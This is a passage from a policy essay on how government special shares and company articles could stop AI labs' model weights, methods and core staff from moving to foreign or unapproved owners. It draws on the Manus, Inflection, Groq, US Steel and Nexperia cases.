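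China's order was a single sentence that cited laws and regulations without explaining how they applied to a Singapore company (Artvoice's *Manus Was Meta's $2 Billion AI Deal And China Just Killed It* (2026)). IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* reports that Beijing based its claim on where Manus had created its technology, not on where the company was registered, and that Manus still had development teams in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought it. The Decoder says that the core team had moved to Singapore. If IBTimes UK is right, Manus had only partly relocated, and much more of the company was still within China's reach.

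Meta complied with the order, although a person briefed on the thinking behind it told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to undo and that the order was more about warning off similar deals and gaining leverage before a Trump–Xi summit, as The Decoder reported. In June, Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026) reported that Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. In August, Manus said it would become independent again and delete user data generated since the day Meta announced the deal. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) called this "a rare unwinding". On 8 October, Manus's parent announced that it had raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than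 $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

Deleting user data does not address whatever Meta's engineers learned in the months when they had Manus's software. Manus also ran largely on other companies' models, so Meta had bought a product, a team and engineering methods, but no frontier weights. Meta could not have returned weights as convincingly.

China could act because the founders, and perhaps some of the staff, were within its reach, and because it was willing to stop people from leaving the country. A special shareholder in a British or American lab would not have that power, so it would have to rely on the company's articles. Articles like those of Rolls-Royce would do little to prevent a relocation. The lab would need the minister's consent to wind up its original company, but it could keep that company and transfer the weights and the research team to a wholly owned subsidiary in another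 country, because the exemption for group transfers applies wherever the subsidiary is.

A Delaware lab may not need a subsidiary to move abroad, because state law lets a corporation convert itself into a foreign company. Foreign law would then largely decide whether the government's share kept its rights. Delaware articles should therefore list conversion as an act that needs consent.

### A clause for ventures and moves

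The earlier draft rule on protected items exempts only wholly owned subsidiaries, so it already prevents a lab from giving weights to a company that has an outside partner. A few additions would cover teaching, moves abroad and partners who join later. In plain words, they might read as follows.

*Without the special shareholder's prior written consent, and whether or not the lab would keep control, the lab may not:*

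- *give a protected item to a company that it does not wholly own, or help such a company to make or use one;*
- *let anyone outside the lab acquire shares in a subsidiary that has a protected item, or an option over its shares, or a right to direct it;*
- *transfer a protected item to a subsidiary that has not adopted this clause in its own articles;*
- *move a protected item, or a large part of the team that develops such items, to another country;*
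- *change the country in which the lab, or a subsidiary that has a protected item, is registered or managed.*

*An item stays protected wherever it is and whichever company owns it.*

The second rule sets no percentage threshold, so the lab would need consent for a 19.9% partner as well as a 49% one. It would ask before the partner's shares were issued, when a refusal is least disruptive. Companies often promise new partners vetoes over changes to a venture's articles, so the subsidiary should adopt the clause before it receives anything. The last sentence borrows an idea that IBTimes UK attributes to Beijing, that technology keeps its origin when its owner moves. The lab's articles bind only the lab and companies that have accepted the clause, whereas China could enforce the idea through its own law.

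The table compares a lab that copied Rolls-Royce's wording with one that adopted these rules.

| What the lab does | Consent under Rolls-Royce's wording? | Consent under the draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a partner take 49% of a subsidiary through new shares | No | Yes |
| Licenses its methods to a venture it controls, which passes them to one the partner controls, as with AMD | Probably not | Yes |
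| Sells 51% of a foreign subsidiary that holds its models | Only if the sale passes the 25% test | Yes |
| Sells most of its business in one country and licenses a model to the buyers, as ByteDance did | Only if the sale passes the 25% test | Yes, if the buyers receive the weights or methods |
| Moves its weights and researchers to its own subsidiary abroad | No | Yes |
| Sets up a venture that resells access to its models | No | No |

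The last row matters commercially. For example, OpenAI and SoftBank set up a joint venture in 2025 to sell AI services to Japanese companies. A venture like that can use the lab's ordinary service, with the weights staying on the lab's own machines, and would then need no permission. A lab designing drugs with a pharmaceutical company could usually do the same, though the partner might pay less for access than for a share of the model.

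The rule about moving staff is the hardest to get right, because leading labs have research offices in several countries and their engineers often travel and change offices. The special shareholder could approve a list of countries for offices and define "a large part" as, say, a tenth of the people who train models, moved within any 12 months. A lab could then open an office in Zurich without asking, but not move its whole research team there over a summer.

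## What if the staff leave and take the know-how with them?

The rules drafted so far cover researchers whom the lab sends abroad or lends to a joint venture, but not those who resign. Since 2024 several large technology companies have hired a start-up's best people as a group and paid the start-up for a licence to its technology, instead of buying the company. Most of these licence-and-hire deals involve no shares, so ownership limits don't apply. A clause on disposals doesn't cover the staff, and it probably doesn't cover the licence, because the licence is normally non-exclusive.

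### The main deals

Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024 with Inflection, maker of the chatbot Pi. Microsoft hired two of Inflection's three founders and most of its 70 employees, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds*. RTTNews' *UK's Antitrust Regulator Clears Microsoft, Inflection AI Partnership* (2024) put the deal's potential value at about $650 million.

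| Deal | Date | Price | Who moved | Shares bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Two founders and most of 70 staff | None reported, though Microsoft had invested earlier |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | Undisclosed, reportedly $2.7 billion | Both founders and some researchers | None reported |
| Amazon and Covariant | August 2024 | Undisclosed | Three founders and about a quarter of staff | None reported |
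| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive, a co-founder and some researchers | None |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion to $20 billion | Chief executive, president and core engineers | None at the time |
| Google and Contextual AI | May 2026 | $80 million to $90 million | Chief executive and more than 20 researchers | None reported |
| Nvidia and Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion | Job offers to 109 staff, while the founders stay | $1 billion |

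OpenAI had negotiated for months to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant, for around $3 billion. Google hired the people it wanted from Windsurf without taking a stake in the company, which could still sell its software to others (Inc.'s *Google Poaches Windsurf's Founder as Top AI Talent Chooses a Big Paycheck*). Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought the rest of Windsurf days later.

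The two prices for Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, come from different news reports, as The National Law Review's *Nvidia-Groq AI Deal* explains. The Decoder's *Amazon acqui-hires Covariant for foundational robotics models and key AI talent* and CNA's *Google DeepMind hires staff from Contextual AI in licensing deal, source says* give details of the smaller deals. In August 2026, Google was also pursuing the technology and staff of the start-up Mechanize for a proposed $1.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026).

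Nvidia's agreement with Poolside is apparently the largest licence-and-hire deal of 2026, and it is the closest to what a frontier lab might do. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*, reports that Nvidia licensed the software Poolside had used to build its AI models. Nvidia also invested $1 billion in the remaining company, which the parties valued at $12 billion before the investment. That gives Nvidia just under 8%, if nobody else invested at the same time. Poolside told its investors in a letter that the deal was neither an acquisition nor an "acquihire" (buying a company to get its staff).

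Amazon's agreement with Decart, announced in November 2026, is larger and structured differently. Amazon is buying Decart's software for running models efficiently on different chips, and hiring its founders, researchers and engineers. The reported price is $7.5 billion for a company of about 120 people, and the deal needs regulatory clearance (Wrobel, in *Amazon to buy Israeli startup Decart for a reported $7.5 billion*). Amazon isn't buying Decart's models, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon to Pay About $7.5 Billion For Decart AI Assets*, so a special share that protected only the model weights would not have let the government refuse the deal.

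### Why regulators called Inflection a merger

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled in September 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, even though Microsoft had not bought the company. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) bases this conclusion on the legal meaning of "enterprise". British merger law applies when two enterprises come under common ownership or control, and the Enterprise Act 2002 defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". In a 2015 case about the ferry company SeaFrance, the Supreme Court distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", such as staff and equipment that a buyer could have found separately on the open market.

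The CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by recruiting individuals and buying licences separately, and whether the extra benefit came from these people and assets having already worked together. It concluded that Microsoft had gained a team with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working". The team could continue Inflection's consumer chatbot work inside Microsoft.

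The licence strengthened the case, but the CMA considered the core team and its know-how sufficient without it. AI technology goes out of date quickly, so a company's intellectual property soon loses its value unless skilled people keep developing it. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not dealt with this kind of hiring deal before.

Microsoft objected that each employee had resigned and accepted an individual offer. No offer depended on anyone else accepting, and some people stayed at Inflection or went elsewhere. Microsoft said it needed the licence only so its new staff could use what they knew without being sued, and that Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone.

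The CMA's best answer was that the employees did make individual choices, but a contract they had not signed made those choices possible. Microsoft and Inflection had first agreed that Inflection and its shareholders would accept money to give up any legal claims over the hiring, and Microsoft's job offers depended on that agreement.

The CMA then cleared the deal, because Pi had few users and rivals didn't regard it as much of a threat. Inflection's British turnover was too small to give the CMA power to review the deal, so it relied on the two companies' combined share of visits to chatbots, which it put at 60–70%. Most of that was ChatGPT, since the CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's. Pi contributed less than 5%. A buyer with no chatbot might have done the same deal without a review.

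Germany's competition authority reached a similar conclusion that November. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes the hiring, together with the agreements on financing and intellectual property, as a de facto takeover. Microsoft had paid more than €400 million, which met Germany's deal-value threshold, but Pi had too few German users for the authority to review the deal. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025), the authority had not previously thought it could deal with such cases. The law firm Noerr reports that the European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger but took no decision on it.

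A lab's articles could borrow the British definition, which covers a group of employees whose know-how lets a particular business activity continue. American tax law similarly treats a "workforce in place" as an asset that a company can buy. The articles should leave out the British tests of turnover, market share and local users. They should also add a numerical threshold, because a lab has to know before it signs a deal whether the definition covers it. The CMA took almost six months and read both companies' internal documents before it decided.

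### What American agencies have done

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must report large purchases of shares or assets to the government before completing them. According to Mondaq's *When Is A Transaction That Avoids HSR A Transaction For Avoidance?*, the FTC office that handles these reports has long held that a non-exclusive licence isn't an asset, whatever its price, and hiring people isn't reportable either. Nvidia could therefore complete the Groq deal without filing.

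The agencies can disregard a structure that companies adopted to avoid filing. But Mondaq's article argues that this rule requires subterfuge and a lack of economic substance, and shouldn't apply to deals like Groq's without evidence of both. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested otherwise in a letter to Nvidia in March 2026. They also argued that Groq's licence would be worth less to other companies now that the people who developed the technology had left.

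American officials have so far mostly investigated and consulted:

- In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI.
- In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that the agency was looking closely at such deals and might issue guidance, but that no "one-size-fits-all rule" could define which ones companies should report (Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry*).
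- In March the FTC and the Justice Department asked for public comments on merger filing, including on how to treat these deals. The FTC accepted comments until 26 May, and it later told a court that it expected to propose a new rule by the end of 2026 (Mondaq's *The HSR Rollercoaster*).
- In September The New York Times reported that the Justice Department had been investigating since shortly after the Groq deal whether Nvidia had tried to avoid a review. People familiar with the inquiry said that the department might fine Nvidia but probably would not require it to undo the deal (The Indian Express' *US regulators are investigating Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq*).

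The law firm Davis Polk warned that the agencies would struggle to define these deals without also requiring filings for many ordinary ones. CCIA (2026), a trade body for technology companies, accepted that companies need clarity but wanted the agencies to show first why their existing powers were insufficient.

Those are fair points about a rule for the whole economy, but a single lab can count its own researchers, which makes the definition easier. The existing powers also apply mainly after staff have moved, and a fine would leave Groq's engineers at Nvidia.

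### How much of the capability is in people's heads

Sociologists of science use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people cannot fully write down. Two studies of tacit knowledge are relevant to how much a lab loses when its staff leave.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of gas laser first built in Canada. None succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in personal contact with someone who had built a working laser, and contact with an intermediary who had only read or heard about it was not enough. Some laboratories failed even with the right contact. One electrical lead had to be short, but the first successful builders had kept it short without knowing that it mattered, so they hadn't mentioned it.

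Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that if the last nuclear weapons designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb, even with the documents in front of it. The American designers they interviewed used powerful computer programs, but needed years of experience to judge when to trust the results. MacKenzie and Spinardi also drew on the history of how the bomb spread. The Soviet Union had detailed descriptions of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and Britain had scientists who had worked on it at Los Alamos, but both took longer than the Manhattan Project to test a bomb.

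The history is weaker evidence than the interviews, because both countries spent much of that time producing plutonium. Unlike a laser or a bomb, code can be copied exactly, so nobody who receives a lab's training software has to discover the length of a hidden wire. Researchers also publish many of their methods. After the Chinese lab DeepSeek described how it had trained its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, other groups reproduced the basic effect in small models within weeks. AI models now write much of the code at leading labs, so a newcomer needs fewer experienced programmers.

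On the other side, three pieces of evidence suggest that people still matter a great deal in AI.

Inflection kept its models, its code and its rights to both, but Microsoft still had to agree to temporarily lend back some of the staff it had hired so they could help their replacements.

Anthropic's founders, some of whom had led the work on GPT-3, left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They had no licence or model weights from OpenAI, but with enough money and computing power they released a competitive chatbot by March 2023.

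The third piece of evidence is the valuation of what the buyers left behind. After Nvidia took Groq's leaders for about $20 billion, investors valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion, Dina reports. Poolside kept its founders, and its remaining business was valued at $12 billion. The two companies do different things, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Departing researchers can easily put some of what they know into words. "We tried that method on a large model and it made the answers worse" takes seconds to say and could save a rival a training run costing millions of dollars. Their judgement about which experiments deserve thousands of chips for a month is even more important. If models take over more of that work, a lab's know-how will increasingly be in its models and experiment records, and the rules about weights and methods will matter more than any rule about staff.

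### Who can be stopped from leaving

A special share can't stop anyone from resigning, and British courts can't order people to keep working for an employer. Rival labs also can't lawfully solve the problem by promising not to hire each other's staff. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other companies give up such promises.

California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids most clauses that bar a person from joining a competitor, and since 2024 the ban has applied even if the person signed the contract in another state. English courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used clauses of up to a year for some staff in Britain. Such a clause delays a move, and a researcher's knowledge may be much less valuable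 a year later.

Duties of confidentiality last longer, but since *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), English courts have distinguished trade secrets, which a former employee must keep secret, from general skill and knowledge, which the employee may use anywhere. Most tacit knowledge falls into the second category.

South Korea and Taiwan go further for a few technologies. A 2022 South Korean law lets a company that holds a designated strategic technology name key experts, with their consent, and sign contracts that limit their moves to foreign competitors. The company can also ask the government for those experts' travel records. In Taiwan, people who have worked on core technologies with substantial government funding need official approval to travel to mainland China, normally until three years after they leave the work.

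In October 2022 the United States also barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and some engineers soon stopped working for Chinese companies. These governments used legislation because no company could have imposed such restrictions through its articles.

A lab can make staying more attractive. Decart's founders have reportedly committed to stay at Amazon for five years, and Amazon will pay in several instalments, according to Israel National News' *Amazon announces $7.5 billion deal for Israeli AI technology*. Shares that staff receive only if they stay have a similar effect, and California allows them.

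### A rule about what the lab does

Although people may leave freely, a licence-and-hire deal needs the start-up's signature. Microsoft wanted a release from legal claims before it made its offers to Inflection's staff. If a government had held a special share in Inflection with a veto over such releases, it could have held up the whole deal without restricting a single employee. The rule for a lab could therefore cover its own part in a move:

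*The lab needs the special shareholder's prior written consent before it:*

- *releases anyone from a duty to keep its unpublished technical information secret, or agrees not to enforce such a duty, including when it settles a lawsuit;*
- *agrees with another organisation, formally or informally, that the other will hire ten or more of its core staff within 12 months, or anyone on an agreed list of key people;*
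- *accepts payment in connection with such a move, or assists it by waiving notice periods, releasing shares early or lending people to teach the new employer's staff.*

"Core staff" would mean people who, in the past two years, had worked directly on training a protected model or had been able to read its weights or training code. Employers under common control would count as one, so a buyer couldn't avoid the rule by hiring nine people through each of two subsidiaries.

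A threshold based on the whole workforce would be much too loose. At a lab with 4,000 employees, the 109 people who received offers from Nvidia would be less than 3% of the staff. If 300 of the 4,000 were core staff, a threshold of a tenth of them would be 30 people, and a deal the size of Google's with Contextual AI could fall below it. A threshold of ten people is somewhat arbitrary, but it is low enough to cover the group that leads the training of a model. A small lab would need a lower one. The list of key people covers cases in which only the founders leave, and the threshold covers cases like Poolside's, in which the founders stay.

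The chief executives of Inflection, Windsurf, Groq and Contextual AI were among those who left. The person best placed to refuse such a deal may therefore have a job offer from the other side. The articles should require directors to tell the special shareholder when they receive such an offer, and bar them from voting on the deal.

The first part of the rule needs an exception, because labs have used confidentiality terms to silence critics as well as to protect secrets. In 2024 OpenAI released former employees from promises not to criticise the company, and a lab shouldn't need a minister's permission to do that. The rule should cover only technical information and leave people free to report wrongdoing to regulators and legislators. Redundancies should also be exempt, unless the lab has arranged for someone else to hire the people it dismisses.

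### Ten resignations and a contract for fifty

Suppose ten core engineers resign from a lab over six months, each for their own reasons, and seven join the same rival. The lab has no agreement with the rival, so the lab does not need consent. The rival gains the engineers' skills and probably a good idea of which approaches the lab has abandoned. A duty to report when five or more core staff join one employer within a year would at least let the special shareholder check for an unwritten agreement.

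The rule could still apply later if the lab sued the rival for using its secrets and the two settled, with the rival paying for a release. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, accused Uber of benefiting from files that a departing engineer had taken. In 2018 Waymo settled for Uber shares worth about $245 million and a ban on Uber using its confidential information in Uber's vehicles. Under the rule, the lab would need consent to settle on terms that let the rival keep using the secrets.

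If a foreign company signed one contract with the lab to hire fifty core engineers, take a non-exclusive licence and pay $5 billion, the lab would need consent under all three parts of the rule. It would still need consent if the company made fifty individual offers instead, as long as the lab had agreed to the plan or signed a release, as Inflection did. The special shareholder could approve the hiring but refuse the licence, or approve both if the engineers stayed in approved countries.

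A refusal wouldn't keep the fifty engineers at the lab. It would remove the $5 billion and the buyer's protection against lawsuits. That might stop a careful American company, but not a foreign one that expected no court to reach it. If the engineers left anyway, the investors would get nothing. Investors would consider that risk when deciding what to pay for the lab's shares, so the government should refuse only buyers it considers dangerous.

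The rule would be least effective if most of a lab's staff chose to leave at once. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. The board had not agreed to anything, so a special shareholder would have had no act to veto. Trade secret law would have offered little protection either, because Microsoft already had a broad licence to OpenAI's technology. To prevent such a move, a government would have had to use its veto in 2019, when OpenAI first agreed to license its technology to Microsoft.

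## What if the lab's parent company changes hands?

A special share in a subsidiary normally lets the government refuse changes in who directly owns the subsidiary's shares. If someone buys the parent company, the parent still owns those shares, but the buyer can now decide who runs the subsidiary and what it does. Lawyers call this an upstream change of control. It matters for AI because several leading labs belong to larger companies, including Google DeepMind (owned by Alphabet) and xAI (owned by SpaceX).

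### DeepMind's chain of owners

Suppose the British government held a special share in DeepMind Technologies Limited, the London company that Google bought in 2014. Companies House, the British company register, lists one controller for the company, DeepMind Holdings Limited. DeepMind Holdings is also an English company, and it has at least 75% of the votes in DeepMind Technologies and can appoint and remove its directors.

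Until November 2019 the register named Alphabet, Google's American parent, as DeepMind's controller. British rules generally require a company to name only the first qualifying company above it, so DeepMind's entry would look the same if Alphabet sold DeepMind Holdings.

DeepMind's direct owner has changed before. Its 2014 accounts name Google Ireland Holdings as its owner and Google Inc. as its ultimate parent, and its 2017 accounts list Google LLC as an intermediate parent. The ultimate parent is now Alphabet, a Delaware corporation that first filed its charter in July 2015, according to its *Certificate of Incorporation*. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, kept control of the group throughout.

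If the special share had required consent for any transfer of DeepMind Technologies' shares, ministers would have had to approve these internal reorganisations. But they would have had no say if Alphabet sold DeepMind Holdings to a foreign state's investment fund, because DeepMind Holdings would still own DeepMind Technologies.

The 15% limits at BAE and Rolls-Royce would do better, because they count a subsidiary's votes as its parent's. But Alphabet is foreign and already controls all of DeepMind's votes, so the government would have to exempt it from the start. An exemption for "the existing shareholder" would still cover DeepMind Holdings after a foreign fund bought it, so the exemption should name Alphabet and end if Alphabet sells that company.

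The National Security and Investment Act would probably already cover a sale of the parent company. It counts indirect acquisitions, and AI is one of the sectors in which buyers must notify ministers in advance. The Act is less useful when the parent's founders lose control without anyone else gaining it, or when the parent keeps the lab but moves the lab's work elsewhere.

### What the US Steel share covers

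The American government's share in US Steel is the closest working model, because US Steel also has a foreign parent. Japan's Nippon Steel bought it for nearly $15 billion in June 2025. US Steel's direct owner is Nippon Steel North America, according to Eurometal's *Nippon completes acquisition of US Steel*.

The share lets the government appoint one director and block the actions listed in US Steel's charter. The charter requires written consent from Donald Trump or his designee while he is president, and from the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. However, Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the White House said the right belongs to "whoever the president is". The list below comes from the June 2025 charter, as quoted in Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy*.

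| Subject | What US Steel may not do without consent | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Change or waive any provision, except as the security agreement allows | None |
| Name and home | Change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home outside the United States | None |
| Investment | Reduce, waive or delay the capital investment set out in a schedule | None stated |
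| Plants | Close, idle or sell the Granite City works in Illinois, or any other production site | June 2027 for Granite City, June 2035 for the rest |
| Trade cases | Go against the two departments' recommendations | None |
| Acquisitions | Make a material purchase of an American business that competes with it or its suppliers | None |
| Prices | Let its average price over six months fall below 85% of a published benchmark | None |
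| Japanese aid | Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government, with some exceptions | None |
| Pay | Cut employees' base salaries | June 2030 |
| Supplies | Materially change where it gets raw materials and steel in the United States, unless the change is meant to benefit the company or its customers | None |

The clause on plants allows temporary idling and closures caused by events outside the company's control. Summaries of the deal, including one by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), also list a veto over moving production or jobs abroad, but the June charter has no separate item for this. US Steel could therefore move some jobs abroad without consent if it kept every plant open and met its investment commitments, unless the security agreement prevents it.

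The list does not cover technology licences, so the charter does not require US Steel to ask anyone before licensing a process for making electrical steel to a foreign competitor. The drafters set a floor for steel prices and protected salaries but not know-how, presumably because the political dispute was about plants and jobs.

The list doesn't cover changes in Nippon Steel's ownership either. The law firm Weil points out that the share is in US Steel, so the government's influence over Nippon Steel extends only to the American business. Nippon Steel could even sell US Steel without triggering any item, because the list restricts what "the Corporation" does and the seller would be its shareholder. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* notes that the charter makes acts without consent "null and void". That provision can't undo a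 sale of Nippon Steel's shares on the Tokyo stock exchange.

CFIUS could fill part of this gap. When a Chinese-controlled company bid for Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, President Obama blocked it in December 2016 from acquiring Aixtron's American business. CFIUS could similarly review a foreign bid for Nippon Steel because the deal would change who ultimately owns US Steel.

US Steel has since adopted a newer charter. In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), the president cites powers under this sixth version, appoints the government's director and names a Commerce Department official to exercise his consent rights. The letter also lists the government, US Steel and Nippon Steel as the parties to the security agreement behind the share, so the Japanese parent has made promises directly to the American government.

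### Nexperia and its Chinese parent

The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia shows how hard it can be to control a parent after a dispute has begun. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, bought Nexperia in 2018, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive.

In late September 2025 the Dutch economy ministry intervened at the chipmaker Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a Cold War law for securing essential supplies. Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case* describes a freeze on Nexperia's assets, whereas The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* says the government had effectively seized control of the company. A government drafting such an order for a lab would need to name model weights, methods and staff transfers, because a freeze on "assets" might not clearly cover them.

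The court case was separate from the ministry's order. Nexperia (2026) says it went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that hears company disputes, to stop mismanagement under Zhang. In October 2025 the court suspended Zhang and transferred the voting rights in Nexperia's shares to an independent trustee. China responded to the intervention by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant for a time, and carmakers including Honda had to halt some production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the court's measures stayed in force.

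On 11 February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation. It found indications that Nexperia's director had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation because he expected sanctions, and that the company had stopped following its agreements with the ministry. The Independent reported that European managers' powers had also shrunk. The ministry's agreements with Nexperia didn't prevent the dispute.

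Nexperia's Chinese operations stopped following instructions from its Dutch headquarters in October 2025. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.19 billion. In August a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, including one held through its equipment arm. The freeze covers about $318 million of assets and lasts until August 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026).

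In November 2026 Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese arm in the Netherlands for an estimated $2 billion. A Dutch court also granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). Days later the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refused. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

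By the end of 2026, a trustee controlled the Dutch company's votes, but the Dutch company did not control its Chinese factories. Nexperia's Chinese arm still needed wafers after it stopped following headquarters' instructions, and it had to find new suppliers. A foreign subsidiary with a lab's weights would need only chips and electricity to keep using them. The Dutch remedy would therefore have worked much less well for a lab that had already sent its weights to its parent's country.

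### Looking through the chain

A lab's articles can trace control up through parent companies by defining an *ultimate controller*. The test identifies who can decide the lab's policy through votes, board seats or contracts, then who can decide that company's policy in the same way, and continues until it reaches someone whom nobody else controls.

The test should apply to each link in the ownership chain, without multiplying the percentages. Suppose a foreign state owns 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a technology group, which owns 51% of a lab. Multiplying the three stakes gives the state 13.3% of the lab, which is below a 15% limit. Yet the state can choose the directors at every level. American sanctions rules avoid this mistake. If a sanctioned person owns at least half of a company, the rules treat that company as sanctioned too, then apply the same test to the companies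 it owns.

The articles also need a consequence for a change of ultimate controller. A *deemed transfer* clause treats the direct shareholder as having transferred its shares on the day of the change, even though it still holds them, so the usual consent trigger applies. Joint-venture agreements often include such clauses. Similarly, section 310(d) of the US Communications Act requires approval to transfer a broadcasting licence, including "by transfer of control of any corporation holding such permit or license".

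The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could therefore review Skydance's takeover of the media company Paramount in 2025, because Paramount's subsidiaries held local television station licences. Before the FCC approved the deal, Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias at CBS, Paramount's news and entertainment network. A look-through rule for labs would create the same risk of the government trading its consent for a favour.

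The FCC uses a shorter procedure when the same people remain in control after a reorganisation. A lab's articles could similarly require only notice when a group changes the holding companies above the lab, as Google did with DeepMind.

Page and Brin have together held a little over half of Alphabet's votes, through shares that carry ten votes each but generally convert to one vote each when sold. If they sold enough of these shares, the votes would be spread among thousands of shareholders and no one would have control. A clause triggered only when someone gains control would not apply. The articles should also cover a controller's loss of control, but require notice rather than consent, since there would be no new controller for the government to refuse.

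If no one controls the parent, the articles could require government consent when one holder reaches, say, 25% of its votes. The lab might not know in time, because an investor who passes America's 5% reporting threshold usually has five business days to report the stake. The lab could reasonably promise to notify the government within two days of such a report. In a negotiated deal, the parent could notify the government before signing, but officials would then have inside information about a listed company and would need to keep it secret.

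### Who is bound

Under section 33 of the Companies Act 2006, a company's articles bind the company and its shareholders. DeepMind's articles would therefore bind DeepMind Holdings but not Alphabet, which owns DeepMind only indirectly, so Alphabet could ignore a clause requiring it to give notice of a takeover. Rolls-Royce's directors must use their powers over subsidiaries to stop prohibited sales, but a subsidiary's directors have no such power over their parent.

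The articles can still attach consequences to things the subsidiary does control, such as the votes on its own shares and what it gives the rest of the group. In plain words, the clause might read as follows:

*If the lab's ultimate controller changes without the special shareholder's prior written consent:*

- *a trustee whom the special shareholder has approved casts the votes on the lab's shares, including votes to appoint directors, until the special shareholder consents or the change is reversed;*
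- *the lab may not give any protected item to the new controller or its group.*

*The lab may not give any protected item to a company above it until its ultimate parent has signed an agreement with the special shareholder.*

The trustee is modelled on the Dutch court's measure at Nexperia. If the votes were only suspended, as under BAE's articles, a lab with a single shareholder would have no one to elect its directors.

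The last rule is based on Britain's energy licences. The standard conditions require an electricity distribution company to obtain an enforceable promise from its ultimate controller not to make the company break its licence. Without that promise, the company generally can't make new agreements with the controller's group. The regulator doesn't have to force the controller to sign, because the controller needs the promise to do business with the company.

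A direct agreement can then require the parent to give notice, accept a particular court's jurisdiction and refuse to sell the lab to an unapproved buyer. If someone buys Alphabet, Alphabet remains bound because it is still the same company. But if Alphabet sells DeepMind Holdings, the buyer isn't bound, so the agreement should prohibit Alphabet from completing the sale until the buyer signs it too.

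The table compares what each instrument would do at DeepMind.

| Event | Consent only for transfers of DeepMind's own shares | Look-through articles | Agreement with Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google puts a new holding company directly above DeepMind | Consent needed | Notice only | Notice only |
| Alphabet sells DeepMind Holdings | Not covered | Consent needed, or a trustee takes the votes | Consent needed, and the buyer must sign |
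| One buyer gains control of Alphabet | Not covered | Consent needed, or a trustee takes the votes | Alphabet must give notice but may be unable to stop the buyer |
| The founders lose control and nobody replaces them | Not covered | Notice only | Notice only |
| Google moves DeepMind's research to California | Not covered | Partly covered | Covered if the agreement limits such moves |

Nippon Steel signed its agreement because it needed the American government's approval to buy US Steel. The *Harvard Law Review* piece *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* lists the terms that Nippon Steel has disclosed, including an $11 billion investment, a promise not to interfere in US Steel's trade cases and American citizens in key management roles. None of these terms concerns the sale of Nippon Steel or US Steel, although the full agreement is confidential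 and may contain other terms.

Alphabet already owns DeepMind, so a British government would probably have to wait for another chance to obtain a veto, such as a request for planning permission and power for a large data centre. The American government could avoid the problem of indirect ownership by taking a special share in Alphabet, but the veto would then also cover an enormous advertising and cloud business that has little to do with frontier models.

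### Draining a lab without selling it

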